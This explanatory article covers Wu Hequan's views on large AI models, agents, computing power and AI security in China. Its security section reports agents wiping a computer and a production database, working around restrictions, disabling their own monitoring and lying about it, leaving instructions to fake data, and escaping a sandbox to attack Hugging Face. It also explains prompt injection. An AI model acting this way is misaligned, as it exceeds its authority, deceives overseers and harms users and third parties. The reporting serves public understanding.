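# Wu Hequan on the risks of large AI models and AI security governance in China

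## Who is Wu Hequan, and where does he speak about AI?

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨, born 1943) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who made his career in optical fibre and broadband networks. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's top honorary and advisory body for engineers. Since 2023 he has spoken regularly at Chinese technology conferences about large AI models (the systems behind chatbots), the software agents that companies build on them, and how both affect the security of networks and factories. He expects agents to take over much of the work that people now do by hand online, and he warns that attackers will use agents too.

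Wu spent decades working out what networks have to carry, and he neither regulates nor builds AI. His background shows in the AI issues he singles out.

### A career in networks

According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Wu Hequan*, he started work in 1964 at the China Academy of Post and Telecommunications, a state research institute. From 1969 to 1993 he worked in Sichuan and Chongqing, at first in a telecommunications factory. He won a national science prize for an optical transmission system that ran at 155 and 622 megabits per second. The system used the synchronous digital hierarchy, a standard for combining many telephone and data channels into one precisely timed stream of light.

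He then became vice-president and chief engineer of the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology, the state institute behind the equipment maker Datang Telecom. The World Economic Forum lists his time there as 1997 to 2003, but another account says he arrived in 1993 and left in January 2002 to become vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The 2002 departure fits better because both accounts say he started the new job that year, though he may have held both posts for a while.

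The Academy of Engineering elected him in 1999, and he was its vice-president until January 2010. A short biographical note in Wu and Han (邬 and 韩, 2020), a page of inscriptions by two academicians in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, confirms the year of his election. The note describes a long career in digital and optical communication and lists him as an adviser to China Information Communication Technologies Group, a state-owned equipment maker. It also lists him as a former president of the Internet Society of China, the national association of the internet industry. He was nominated for that presidency in July 2013, so he left it sometime between then and mid-2020. The heading of his World Economic Forum profile still gives his title as president of the society.

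He also directed the expert committee of China's Next Generation Internet project, a state programme to build networks on IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. His review of the telecommunications part of the 863 programme, the state's high-technology research plan, gives a fair idea of how he thinks. *对我国通信高技术研究的世纪开局的述评* (邬, 2004) begins with changes in the services people used, then turns to the research those changes called for in new information networks, high-capacity optical transport and mobile systems beyond the third generation.

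Two decades later he approached AI the same way. On 23 July 2025 he gave a keynote at the China Internet Conference in Beijing on how agents are renewing the internet, and much of the China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2025) account of it concerns traffic. According to his figures, AI accounted for 48% of the growth in internet traffic between 2021 and 2024. Uploads had risen from 10–15% of traffic to 40–50%, and the share passing through nodes at the edge of the network had risen from under 15% to 65%. The newspaper gives no source for these figures.

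The report does name sources for Wu's figures on AI users in China. He took the figure of 249 million at the end of 2024 from the China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official internet statistics, and the figure of 570 million in May 2025 from QuestMobile, a commercial tracker of app use. The report presents this as a doubling in half a year, but the two organisations count users differently, so some of the increase may come from the change of source.

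### What an academician's word counts for

An academician (院士) is an elected member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering or the Chinese Academy of Sciences and holds the title for life. The state honours academicians with ceremony. On 8 July 2026 both academies held their members' assemblies in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing, together with the national science awards. Xinhua's (新华社) report, *第1视点｜今天，他们获颁国家最高科学技术奖* (2026), named the venue and then went straight to Xi Jinping and his official titles. Days later the Academy of Engineering's new president set out four commitments to serve a strong country and national rejuvenation, according to China News Service (中新网) in *中国工程院新任院长提出四个坚守 服务强国建设和民族复兴* (2026). The state expects members to be useful to it and listens to them in return.

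The World Economic Forum lists Wu as an adviser to the national basic research programme and as vice-director of the Advisory Committee for State Informatization, which advised on the spread of computing and networks through government and the economy. He also sat for two terms on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the main political advisory body. Academicians also help decide who else gets recognition. Wu was one of three nominators of the video-coding group at Peking University that won the only team award in the Chinese Institute of Electronics' 2022 prizes (中国电子学会, 2023).

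The press can use the title "academician" as a credential in place of a name. The headline of Xiao (肖, 2026), *如何给智能体划边界？*, refers to an "academician" on the risks of AI, and only the text identifies him as Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist at Guangzhou University.

Binding rules come from ministries and regulators, so an academician's speech is not government policy. Academicians also stress different dangers. Fang, speaking on 20 November 2026, worried about agents that overstep their authority with no attacker involved. He proposed letting AI systems plan but not rewrite their final goals, and call tools but not widen their own permissions. Zhang (张, 2026) reports in *智涌乌镇，触摸未来* that Yun Xiaochun, another engineering academician, told the Wuzhen summit that month that a little malicious training data can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and that robots can do irreversible physical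 harm. Wu talks more about hostile agents that attack networks. These concerns are compatible, but none of them alone establishes an official position. Wu's frequent invitations show that he has standing, but they are weak evidence that he shaped a particular rule.

### The vocabulary

Four terms come up throughout his speeches. A **large model** (大模型) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, images or other data. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, which is enough for it to answer questions, draft documents and write code.

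An **AI agent** (智能体) is a system built on a large model that plans and carries out tasks by using software tools, memory and sometimes other models. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said in August 2025 that a large model lacks "hands and feet", which an agent supplies. Huanqiu (环球网), in *360周鸿祎使用自动驾驶分级解析AI Agent的五个级别* (2025), also reports his ranking of agents, which rises from chat assistants to tools that follow a workflow set by a person, then agents that plan for themselves, then teams of agents. The ranking is useful, but Zhou's example of a breakthrough at the team level was 360's own product. Wu's account at the China Internet Conference emphasized the human role. Users stop operating the software step by step, and they supervise and make decisions while the agent does the work.

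**Hallucination** is false or invented output that a model presents as fact. It happens because models produce plausible text, which need not be true. A careful user may catch a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent can act on the error. At a forum in Tianjin in May 2025, Zhou gave the examples of an important email sent by mistake and a production line brought to a halt, as reported in Huanqiu's *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (2025).

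The word **anquan** (安全) causes the most trouble in translation because it means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "security" for protection against attackers and "safety" for keeping a system from causing harm itself. In *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (Economic Information Daily, 经济参考报, 2026), an executive at the hotel-robot maker Yunji says that customers used to ask whether their data might leak. Now they also ask why the AI made a certain decision and whether anyone can trace a fault afterwards. The newspaper treats both as questions of *anquan*. The right English word depends on context, and for Wu it is usually "security" because he so often speaks about attacks and defences.

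### The forums

His clearest institutional tie is to the Internet Security Conference, a yearly cybersecurity event in Beijing, where he is honorary chairman. Zhou is the chairman, and his company, 360, features prominently in the event. Huanqiu's preview of the 2026 meeting, *ISC.AI 2026定档6月24日* (2026), draws heavily on Zhou's forecast that 2026 would be the year of ten billion agents and lists 360 products to be shown there, including an agent that hunts for software flaws. The company also used the meeting to launch a certification scheme for instructors who train agent engineers. Academicians and former officials speak at the conference, but it also promotes 360, which sells cybersecurity products.

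The conference opened on 24 June 2026 with the theme of security moving from "human against human" to "AI against AI", and Wu's remarks fit that theme. *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (Economic Daily 经济日报, 2026) reports that he described attacks in which many agents work together and called for a move from passive defence to "active immunity", meaning security that predicts and blocks attacks instead of repairing damage afterwards. He also advised vendors to stop selling products such as firewalls and to sell continuous protection as a service. The same article cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that China's cybersecurity market would pass 80 billion yuan in 2026. Vendors in the audience therefore had a financial reason to welcome a speaker who said their old products were inadequate. Wu may well be right about that, and his telecommunications background gives him grounds for an opinion, but one would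 not expect a speaker at a security trade show to say that the threat is overstated.

Six days later, at the 2026 Industrial Internet Conference on 30 June, Wu discussed agents mainly as a way to run factories, as Cheng Zijiao (程, 2026) reports in *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2026年产业正式迈入智能体工业互联网新阶段*. He focused on practical obstacles, such as controllers with too little computing power and agents from different suppliers that cannot work together. He also called for industrial control systems to be kept isolated, but he treated security as one requirement of a production system, whereas it had been the reason for the 24 June meeting. He comes across as less alarmed in this coverage than in that of 24 June, and more as an engineer with problems to fix.

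Wu returns to his old field when he speaks at meetings of network specialists. On 16 October 2026 he gave a keynote on the evolution of internet architecture at the Future Network conference in Nanjing, which the city government hosted.

The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province, draws a broader crowd. The organization that runs it was founded in July 2022 and is based in Beijing. China Daily (2025) reports that its founders include the mobile industry association GSMA, two Chinese internet agencies, and the companies Alibaba and Tencent. At the 2026 summit, held from 2 to 5 November, the Zhejiang government put on a forum about AI as a source of growth, according to Xinhuanet (新华网), in *2026世界互联网大会乌镇峰会“发展新质生产力强劲增量看AI”论坛* (2026). Speakers at Wuzhen therefore address officials, platform companies and foreign guests together, and discussion there focuses more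 on growth, international cooperation and governance than on the details of defence.

Cheng Yu (2024), in *AI holds key to internet sector's evolution*, quoted Wu's comments from the 2024 summit in China Daily on 22 November 2024. The article covered technology leaders who saw AI as the next force to drive a Chinese internet sector under pressure to find new growth. China Daily, Economic Daily and Beijing News, which published Cheng Zijiao's report, all took his comments from conferences, and none of the three pieces is a question-and-answer interview. Conference organisers therefore have a good deal of influence over his public record on AI, because they choose the themes that reporters come to cover.

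### How far the record can be trusted

Most of what Wu has said about AI survives in press summaries and edited excerpts, which vary widely in how closely they follow his words. Economic Daily puts "active immunity" in quotation marks, so that phrase can safely be attributed to him. It paraphrases his description of how agents attack, so a striking expression there, such as "saturation attack", could be Wu's or the reporters'. Cheng Zijiao quotes no full sentence of his. The Nanjing keynote is the most poorly reported. In Chen (陈, 2026), *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：智能体时代倒逼互联网架构演进*, the headline attributes to Wu the argument that the age of agents is forcing the internet's architecture to change, but the text gives the occasion and title of the lecture without any of the reasoning.

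The date on an article may not be the date of the speech. Economic Daily, for example, ran its article on 8 July, two weeks after the conference opened. In English versions, the translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" where Wu said *anquan*. The coverage is a reasonable guide to what he argued, but often not to how firmly he argued it, because short reports tend to drop qualifications. A prediction reported without conditions may have had them when he made it.

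## What does he think large models can do, and what does China need to build and use them?

In an interview with China Economic Times, published in English by China Daily as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu said large models answer questions and draft documents well but struggle with practical tasks in industry. He described them as "essentially language models" that compute the most probable output, and said they lack real perception and understanding of the physical world and are prone to hallucination.

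### From probable text to false statements

Wu only briefly explains how language models generate text. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The first stage of training raises the probability of whatever token came next in the training text, without checking whether any sentence is true.

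This hardly matters for well-known facts, because the most likely way to finish a sentence about the capital of France is also the true one. It matters more for a detail like the tightening torque for a bolt on an obscure pump. If the training text includes hundreds of manuals for similar pumps but none for that one, the most likely answer is a number in the right units and roughly the right range. That number may well be wrong, and an engineer couldn't tell from the wording.

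A model without sensors cannot measure the bolt either, which is why Wu's point about perception matters here. Industrial jobs also have many steps, so small error rates compound. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a twenty-step job correctly about 36% of the time.

Wu's description fits the first stage of training best. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (李, 2025), Li Guojie, a computer scientist and fellow member of the Academy of Engineering, credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with using reinforcement learning to draw reasoning ability directly out of a base model, with far fewer labelled examples. The model still picks tokens by probability, but the training has made text that solves the problem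 more likely.

### What agents add

Wu's remedy is the AI agent, which he says has two abilities that a model alone lacks. One is "closed-loop iteration", in which the agent acts, observes the result, stores what worked and avoids repeating its mistakes. The other is access to tools, including outside databases and other models.

In the pump example, an agent would look up the torque in the manufacturer's database instead of guessing. After the repair, it could read the vibration sensor, find that the pump still shakes, and record that the alignment should come before the bolts next time. The sensor reading partly makes up for the missing perception. The agent's memory is usually a set of notes stored outside the model that the software feeds back in, so a wrong note can spoil later jobs too. Wu acknowledges that agents lack effective ways to verify what they have learned.

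He also proposes dividing work between people and agents. He says people are good at high-level decisions, emotional judgment and innovative thinking, while agents are good at repetitive work, coordinating many resources and executing tasks accurately. He also says agents are light enough to run on phones and wearable devices, which is true of the agent software, although the large model behind it often runs in a data centre.

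### How the argument stands in late 2026

Wu's remark about probable output would be wrong if it meant that such systems cannot reason at an expert level. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof contained a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with leaving innovative thinking to people.

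Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check a formal proof line by line and reject a hallucinated step. Physics has no such checker, but the results there are nearly as strong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

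The evidence from robots supports Wu's view more. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. So models can now perceive a factory well enough to do some work in it, but at that success rate, a line that packs a part every thirty seconds would still have about five failures an hour. General-purpose language models do worse. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the one that almost passed the physics test, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

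Qiu Xipeng, a Fudan University professor who also works on commercial models, shares Wu's expectation that much of the improvement in models will come from what surrounds them. He made this point at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In The Paper's (澎湃新闻) *邱锡鹏：下一代AI缺的不是更多模态，而是理解情境* (2026), he said that models still don't understand the world nearly well enough. A model may recognize a person and a sentence and still miss what the person means. For example, "it doesn't matter" can comfort someone or hide disappointment. Qiu wants supporting software that turns a messy scene into information a model can use, much as coding tools connect a model to a code library and its tests.

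### Chinese training text

Chinese developers have worried about the supply of Chinese training text since ChatGPT appeared, though Wu's interview does not discuss it. A February 2023 Financial Times report, excerpted in Language Log's *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*, said an earlier chatbot from the search company Baidu could not give the birthday of Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma. Analysts pointed to a lack of high-quality Chinese text online.

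Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang (2025), in *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”*, say there is about eight times as much English text and data as Chinese. The ratio is a rough estimate from research by Alibaba's own institute. They also say that training text is hard to access because companies often do not know where theirs came from or who owns it, so they keep it to themselves to avoid the legal risk of publishing it.

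Figures in the same paper make the shortage look less severe. DeepSeek trained its first language model on about 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English, its second on 8.1 trillion in several languages and its third on 14.8 trillion, with a larger share of mathematics and programming. A Chinese company could therefore increase its training text sevenfold even if the Chinese internet did not grow, because models also learn from other languages and from code. The shortage probably matters more for knowledge that exists mainly in Chinese, such as local regulations or a Chinese factory's maintenance records.

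Li Xingteng and colleagues also argue that models trained on English text inevitably lean towards mainstream Western values, and they want more text that reflects Chinese culture and values. They propose a national platform with a central catalogue and regional data stores, and suggest that its operators include the state telecom carriers.

### Computing power and chips

Wu is more direct about computing power. In China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (13 May 2025), he said that each yuan invested in it adds 3 to 4 yuan to GDP, and he called expanding the supply "critical" in the global race for AI leadership. He also expected software and services built on AI to become a major source of growth. The article doesn't explain how the multiplier was calculated. The figure could include spending on construction, or sales that would have happened anyway, so it is weak evidence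 for any particular investment.

The article also gives official capacity figures. At the end of 2024, China had 280 EFLOPS of computing power, including 90 for AI. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The 2025 target was 300 EFLOPS, with 35%, or about 105, for AI. These totals add up machines all over the country, but training a leading model takes thousands of fast chips working closely together. *China Has Large-Scale But Weak AI Computing Power, Experts Say* (Jin, 2023) quotes an expert who thought China was strong in overall scale but behind the United States in computing for AI, partly because of chips.

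Another academician, Qian Depei, estimated that training a model with ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) takes about 68 times the computing (Li Sihui and colleagues, 2026, *多位院士齐聚光谷，探讨人工智能前沿技术*). By a common rule of thumb, the computing needed for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Ten times the parameters on the same text would then need only ten times the computing, so Qian's figure implies nearly seven times the text as well.

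Qian's estimate also closely matches Li Guojie's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, in which GPT-4 has about ten times as many parameters and takes nearly 70 times as much computing. If the estimate comes from that comparison, it reflects a single step between one company's models and should not be treated as a general rule.

Wu's remarks in the 2025 article mention neither DeepSeek nor the American export controls on advanced AI chips, but events since then have borne out his emphasis on supply. Chinese developers had got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business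 Times (November 2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips abroad. A higher national total of EFLOPS does not guarantee such a company access to the particular chips it needs.

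### DeepSeek and the case for open models

Three months before Wu commented on computing power, Li Guojie drew a different lesson from DeepSeek's success. He thought AI was moving from adding more hardware to using it efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so it does about one-eighteenth of the calculation it would do if it used them all. Each layer contains 256 specialized parts, called experts, and the software sends each token to a few of them. A second change cut the model's working memory to between 5% and 13% of what other large models use.

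Li still thought computing power mattered. He expected most future demand for it to come from running models, since far more machines run them than train them. His view is compatible with Wu's, though Li would probably put a larger share of new spending into software than Wu would, especially into an alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia programming system that ties developers to Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek also made its models open-weight by publishing their parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Li thought this solved a problem that had held AI back in industry. Many companies would not send confidential data to another firm's AI service for fear of giving away their methods. With a downloaded model, a manufacturer can build its own specialized version on machines with no internet connection.

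In October 2025, Wu's academy named DeepSeek's models and an Nvidia chip among the world's ten leading engineering achievements (Jin, 2025, *Chinese Academy of Engineering Honors DeepSeek, Nvidia for AI Breakthroughs*). This was the academy's judgment, not necessarily Wu's.

Chinese open models have since grown much larger. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the world's largest open model by parameter count, at 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek's design shows why size alone is a poor guide to cost or ability. A better sign of ability is that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best closed American models are still some months ahead.

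Openness is also a business decision that a company can reverse. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its parameters, Bloomberg reported that month in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. The Chinese government has tried to leave room for open releases. Its October 2026 draft of export controls on 23 AI technologies exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

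### Addresses and connections for agents

Wu's own contribution on infrastructure concerns the network that connects computers. In August 2026 he gave a speech on the internet's basic resources, the identifiers that must be unique across the whole network, such as IP addresses and domain names. Chen Haoxing (陈, 2026) reports in *邬贺铨：AI兴起 互联网基础资源技术创新正当时* that Wu wants a system of names and lookups suited to agents. An agent has to find another agent and identify which one it has reached, much as a browser finds a website by its name.

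He compared two ways of keeping such names unique. A central hierarchy, like the one that runs today's domain names, is mature and has the advantage of coming first, but it concentrates control. An alliance of separate bodies could also guarantee uniqueness, and Wu said each has strengths and weaknesses. He believes that, for historical reasons, China has usually been passive in obtaining these resources, and he sees agents as a rare chance for it to help lead. His argument is partly about national standing. The technical need for a new naming system is less certain, because agents can already use ordinary web addresses and Chen's report does not explain where those would fail.

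At a conference on 6G, the next generation of mobile technology, Wu said that phones alone could not produce enough new traffic to support a new generation and that growth would come from machines and immersive devices. According to Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：未来6G的流量增长主要来自终端结构的调整 单靠手机带不起代际增长* (2026), he said consumers mainly need bandwidth, whereas business users also need short delays, reliability and precise synchronization. He wants a single standard to serve both. A factory that sends sensor readings to a model on a distant server depends on the qualities he listed for business users.

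### Agents in the factory

Wu brought these needs together in a speech to the Industrial Internet Conference on 30 June 2026. An industrial internet platform is software that connects a factory's machines and sensors to the systems that plan its work. Cheng Zijiao (程) reports that Wu traced three generations of platform, without describing them, and presented a system built around industrial agents as the fourth.

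Wu said the new system combines agents with industry models (large models adapted to one sector) and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts, such as which bearing belongs to which pump). Together they would run closed loops across several machines and production lines, in which agents choose actions based on sensor readings, machines carry them out, and new readings guide the next decision. Suppliers would sell this as "agents as a service", so a factory could rent an agent much as it now rents cloud software. Wu expects such production systems to learn, adapt and evolve by themselves.

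Early reported results fall well short of a factory that improves itself. Inspur Yunzhou, an industrial software company, told China Daily that a model it had adapted for a cable manufacturer raised productivity by 20% and maintenance efficiency by 30%. These are the supplier's own figures for one customer.

Wu said that China had largely finished laying out its industrial internet infrastructure and that the emphasis was shifting to wider use of AI. He must have meant networks and platforms, because the first of his three bottlenecks is the weak computing power of factory-floor devices. These include industrial PCs and programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that run machines. A large model can need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than a controller has. A factory can use a much smaller model, buy new hardware, or send the data to a server and accept the delay.

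The second bottleneck is the lack of common standards between suppliers' agents. Suppose one company's agent runs a robot arm and another's runs the conveyor that feeds it. The two agents need the same definition of "ready", the same units, and a rule for which one yields when the line backs up. Connecting ten suppliers' agents pair by pair takes 45 links, but with a shared standard each supplier builds only one connection. Wu wants the whole supply chain to work on the bottlenecks during the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030.

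The last one, the conflict between deterministic control and probabilistic inference, will be the hardest to remove with funding or discussion. For example, a metal press may have a light beam across its opening. The controller checks the beam every 10 milliseconds and stops the press if something breaks the beam. The same input always gives the same output by the same deadline. If the press closes at half a metre a second, it travels 5 millimetres between checks.

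Suppose a factory replaces the beam and the rule with a camera and a model that judges whether a hand is in the way. The model takes 300 milliseconds, during which the press travels 15 centimetres. If the press makes ten strokes a minute and the model judges 99.9% of them correctly, it will still make about five wrong judgments in an eight-hour shift. Some will only stop the press unnecessarily, but others could cause someone to lose a hand. Developers can make a model give the same answer to the same image every time, but the answer may still be wrong, and a slight change in the light may produce a different one.

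The usual solution is to keep the model separate from the safety rule. The model can analyze the previous day's output and suggest a new pressure or speed, but the controller accepts the suggestion only within fixed limits. Wu's call to isolate control systems fits this approach, as does his advice to build up cloud platforms in layers and introduce cooperation between autonomous agents step by step.

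Deng Zhonghan, an engineering academician who leads a Chinese chip programme, wants to build the limits into the computing hardware. In *中国工程院院士邓中翰：将CPU所承载的规则约束嵌入大模型底层，可减少AI幻觉*, Zhang Shoulin (张, 2026) reports Deng's proposal to pair the graphics processors that run a model with conventional processors that hold rules about logic, cause and physical conditions. The rules would block predictions that break them. Deng's team makes such chips. The article does not report a measured fall in hallucinations. Fixed limits of either sort would stop a model from setting the press to an impossible pressure, but they would allow a pressure that is within range but wrong for that batch of steel.

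## Which security risks does he see in large models and AI agents?

Almost all of Wu's reported warnings about AI security concern agents. He has said much less about chatbots and the text, pictures and video that models generate, and some of those comments were hopeful.

### Chatbots and generated content

At the opening of the 2023 Internet Security Conference, Wu said AI would reshape how people produce and consume digital content, Global Times reported. He warned in general terms that traditional defences urgently needed upgrading, and used an old Chinese saying, roughly that when virtue climbs a foot the devil climbs ten. In the same article, Shang Bing, who then headed the Internet Society of China, listed data leaks, false information and discriminatory algorithms as risks.

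Wu Hequan is easy to confuse with Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴), an engineering academician who works on digital switching, because "academician Wu" could mean either man in English. Wu Jiangxing told the 2024 conference that security problems were the biggest obstacle to wider use of AI, according to Global Times.

Wu discusses privacy mainly in connection with agents. He told China Economic Times that agents have such deep access to users' behaviour and private information that poor data management can easily lead to a breach. A chatbot receives what the user types, but an agent that books a trip may need the user's calendar, location, contacts and bank card. Chatbots can also leak data when an employee pastes a confidential document into another company's service, or when a model repeats private text from its training corpus.

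Global Times and China Daily report no view from Wu on deepfakes, which are generated images, voices or videos that imitate real people. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu and a foreign member of Wu's academy, told China Economic Times in November 2026 that a digital double of a person now takes seconds to make. More than twenty years ago, a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory spent three months collecting footage and recordings of him to build one, and he said the result was less convincing than today's.

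### Bad information and conflicting agents

The interview, which China Daily excerpted on 2 March 2026, is also Wu's most systematic account of what can go wrong with agents.

He said agents easily absorb false information and reason incorrectly from it. Suppose a purchasing agent reads on a forum that one pump seal can replace another. It orders the seal and, when the order goes through, saves a note that the substitution worked, although nobody has fitted the seal yet. Months later, another agent reads the note, treats the substitution as proven, and orders fifty.

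OpenAI disclosed a related problem in 2026. During a long job, a model may summarize its progress so that work can continue from the summary. The Paper reported on 29 September that some models left instructions in these summaries to invent missing data or hide errors. The next stage of the job then starts from bad information that came from inside the system, so a check on outside sources would miss it.

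Attackers can also plant the false information. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer at Ant Group, told a Chinese computing congress in October 2026 that agents are clever but childish and very easily misled. According to China Youth Daily, he said attackers could get in through the knowledge bases, databases and tools behind an agent.

Wu also warned that cooperating agents can make conflicting decisions and compete for resources. This can happen even when every agent works as designed. A factory might have one agent that keeps stock low and another that keeps machines running. The maintenance agent orders spare bearings, the stock agent cancels them as surplus, and the maintenance agent orders them again.

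### Acting without permission

Wu was also concerned that agents' autonomy lets them overstep their authority and act without human approval. At the October congress, Tsinghua University professor Xu Ke said one of his students had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data.

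People give agents orders in ordinary language, and Wei said its ambiguity makes it hard to define where an agent's authority ends. Fang Binxing, the academician who wants agents barred from widening their own permissions, also blames training. In Song Yajuan's report for the news site Guangming Online, he says reinforcement learning optimizes for the best result and can weaken safety constraints. If the score depends only on whether the task was completed, a run that broke a rule scores as high as one that did not, and training reinforces both. Fang sees no evidence that AI is conscious, but he thinks the danger does not depend on consciousness. An agent can treat human intervention as an obstacle if its goal outweighs its constraints.

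Most of the year's known incidents happened after Wu gave his interview, and they support his view of the risks. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that one of OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

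*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

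These cases show that agents sometimes exceed their authority, but not how often, because the companies have not said how many tasks ran without trouble. The Paper points out that some of the incidents happened because testers had mistakenly left an internet connection open. An agent that uses such a connection is still a problem, but an easier one to fix than an agent that breaks through security controls.

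Wu said it is extremely difficult to work out who is liable after an accident, because the cause may lie in the training of the large model, the tools, biases in the agent's memory or an ambiguous instruction from a person. In April a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a software company called PocketOS and disrupted its customers' business, although the data was later recovered. The agent, Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude. One company had trained the model, another had built the agent around it, and a third had given it access to the database, so each could argue that another was at fault.

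Ambiguous instructions have also caused problems. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, even though it had built the models and could examine its own records. A hospital or a small manufacturer would have much less information for investigating such an incident.

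Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, says an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so liability must fall on the people, organizations or platforms behind it. This does not settle Wu's question of how to divide liability among them.

### What a hacked agent exposes

Wu said that hacking an AI agent creates a risk to the whole system, since an agent can use apps, databases and other tools. A stolen email password exposes one account, but an intruder who controls an agent can reach everything the agent can, which might include the email, the customer database and the payment system. The agent's actions may also look normal in the logs, since it uses those systems every day.

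An attacker may not need a password to misdirect a language model, because the model takes in its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence that an attacker plants in a web page or email can therefore act as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that such text could also get an agent to copy it into later emails and files, where other agents might read it.

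Data can also leak without an attacker. In another case that OpenAI disclosed that month, several agents were preparing a workbook together but could not read one another's local files, so they put the files on a public hosting site. Wu attributes privacy breaches to poor data management, and he seems to be right in this case, since the agents had no safe way to share the files.

### Attacks by agents

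In the interview, Wu mostly describes agents as unreliable assistants that someone might hijack. At the Internet Security Conference on 24 June 2026, he described agents that attackers build to carry out attacks. According to Economic Daily, he said these agents make their own decisions, work in groups and keep evolving.

Traditional attacks depend heavily on human operators, but Wu said an AI agent can survey its target, plan a route and carry out the intrusion itself. Several agents can share what they find, divide the work and attack through many entry points at once. They can also use what they learn from each encounter with a defence to improve the next attack. He said defenders who respond to incidents one at a time will always be slightly too late.

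Many AI agents attacking at once can overwhelm a security team. Three analysts who each need 20 minutes to examine an alarm can handle nine an hour, which may be enough against one human intruder. If fifty agents each set off two alarms an hour, the team falls behind by 91 alarms every hour, and the serious one may be anywhere in the queue.

None of these features is new by itself, but agents can both adapt and multiply, which is probably the best case for Wu's claim that they change the nature of an attack. Computer worms, which have spread without human direction since the 1980s, follow fixed instructions. Criminal gangs cooperate and learn from failure, but they have only so many skilled people.

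A month after the speech, an incident showed all three features. China News Service reported on 26 July that OpenAI had admitted that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. An independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Later agents reused information and methods that earlier ones had left behind.

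This kind of learning is like reading a colleague's notes, since the investigators' finding does not require the models themselves to have changed. The incident also combines elements of Wu's two accounts. It looked like the coordinated attack he had described in June, but no criminal had ordered it. The agents had exceeded their authority during a test, as in his March interview. The incident shows that groups of agents can attack in this way, but not that criminals already use them on such a scale.

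Figures on software flaws also give him some support. Clubic (November 2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

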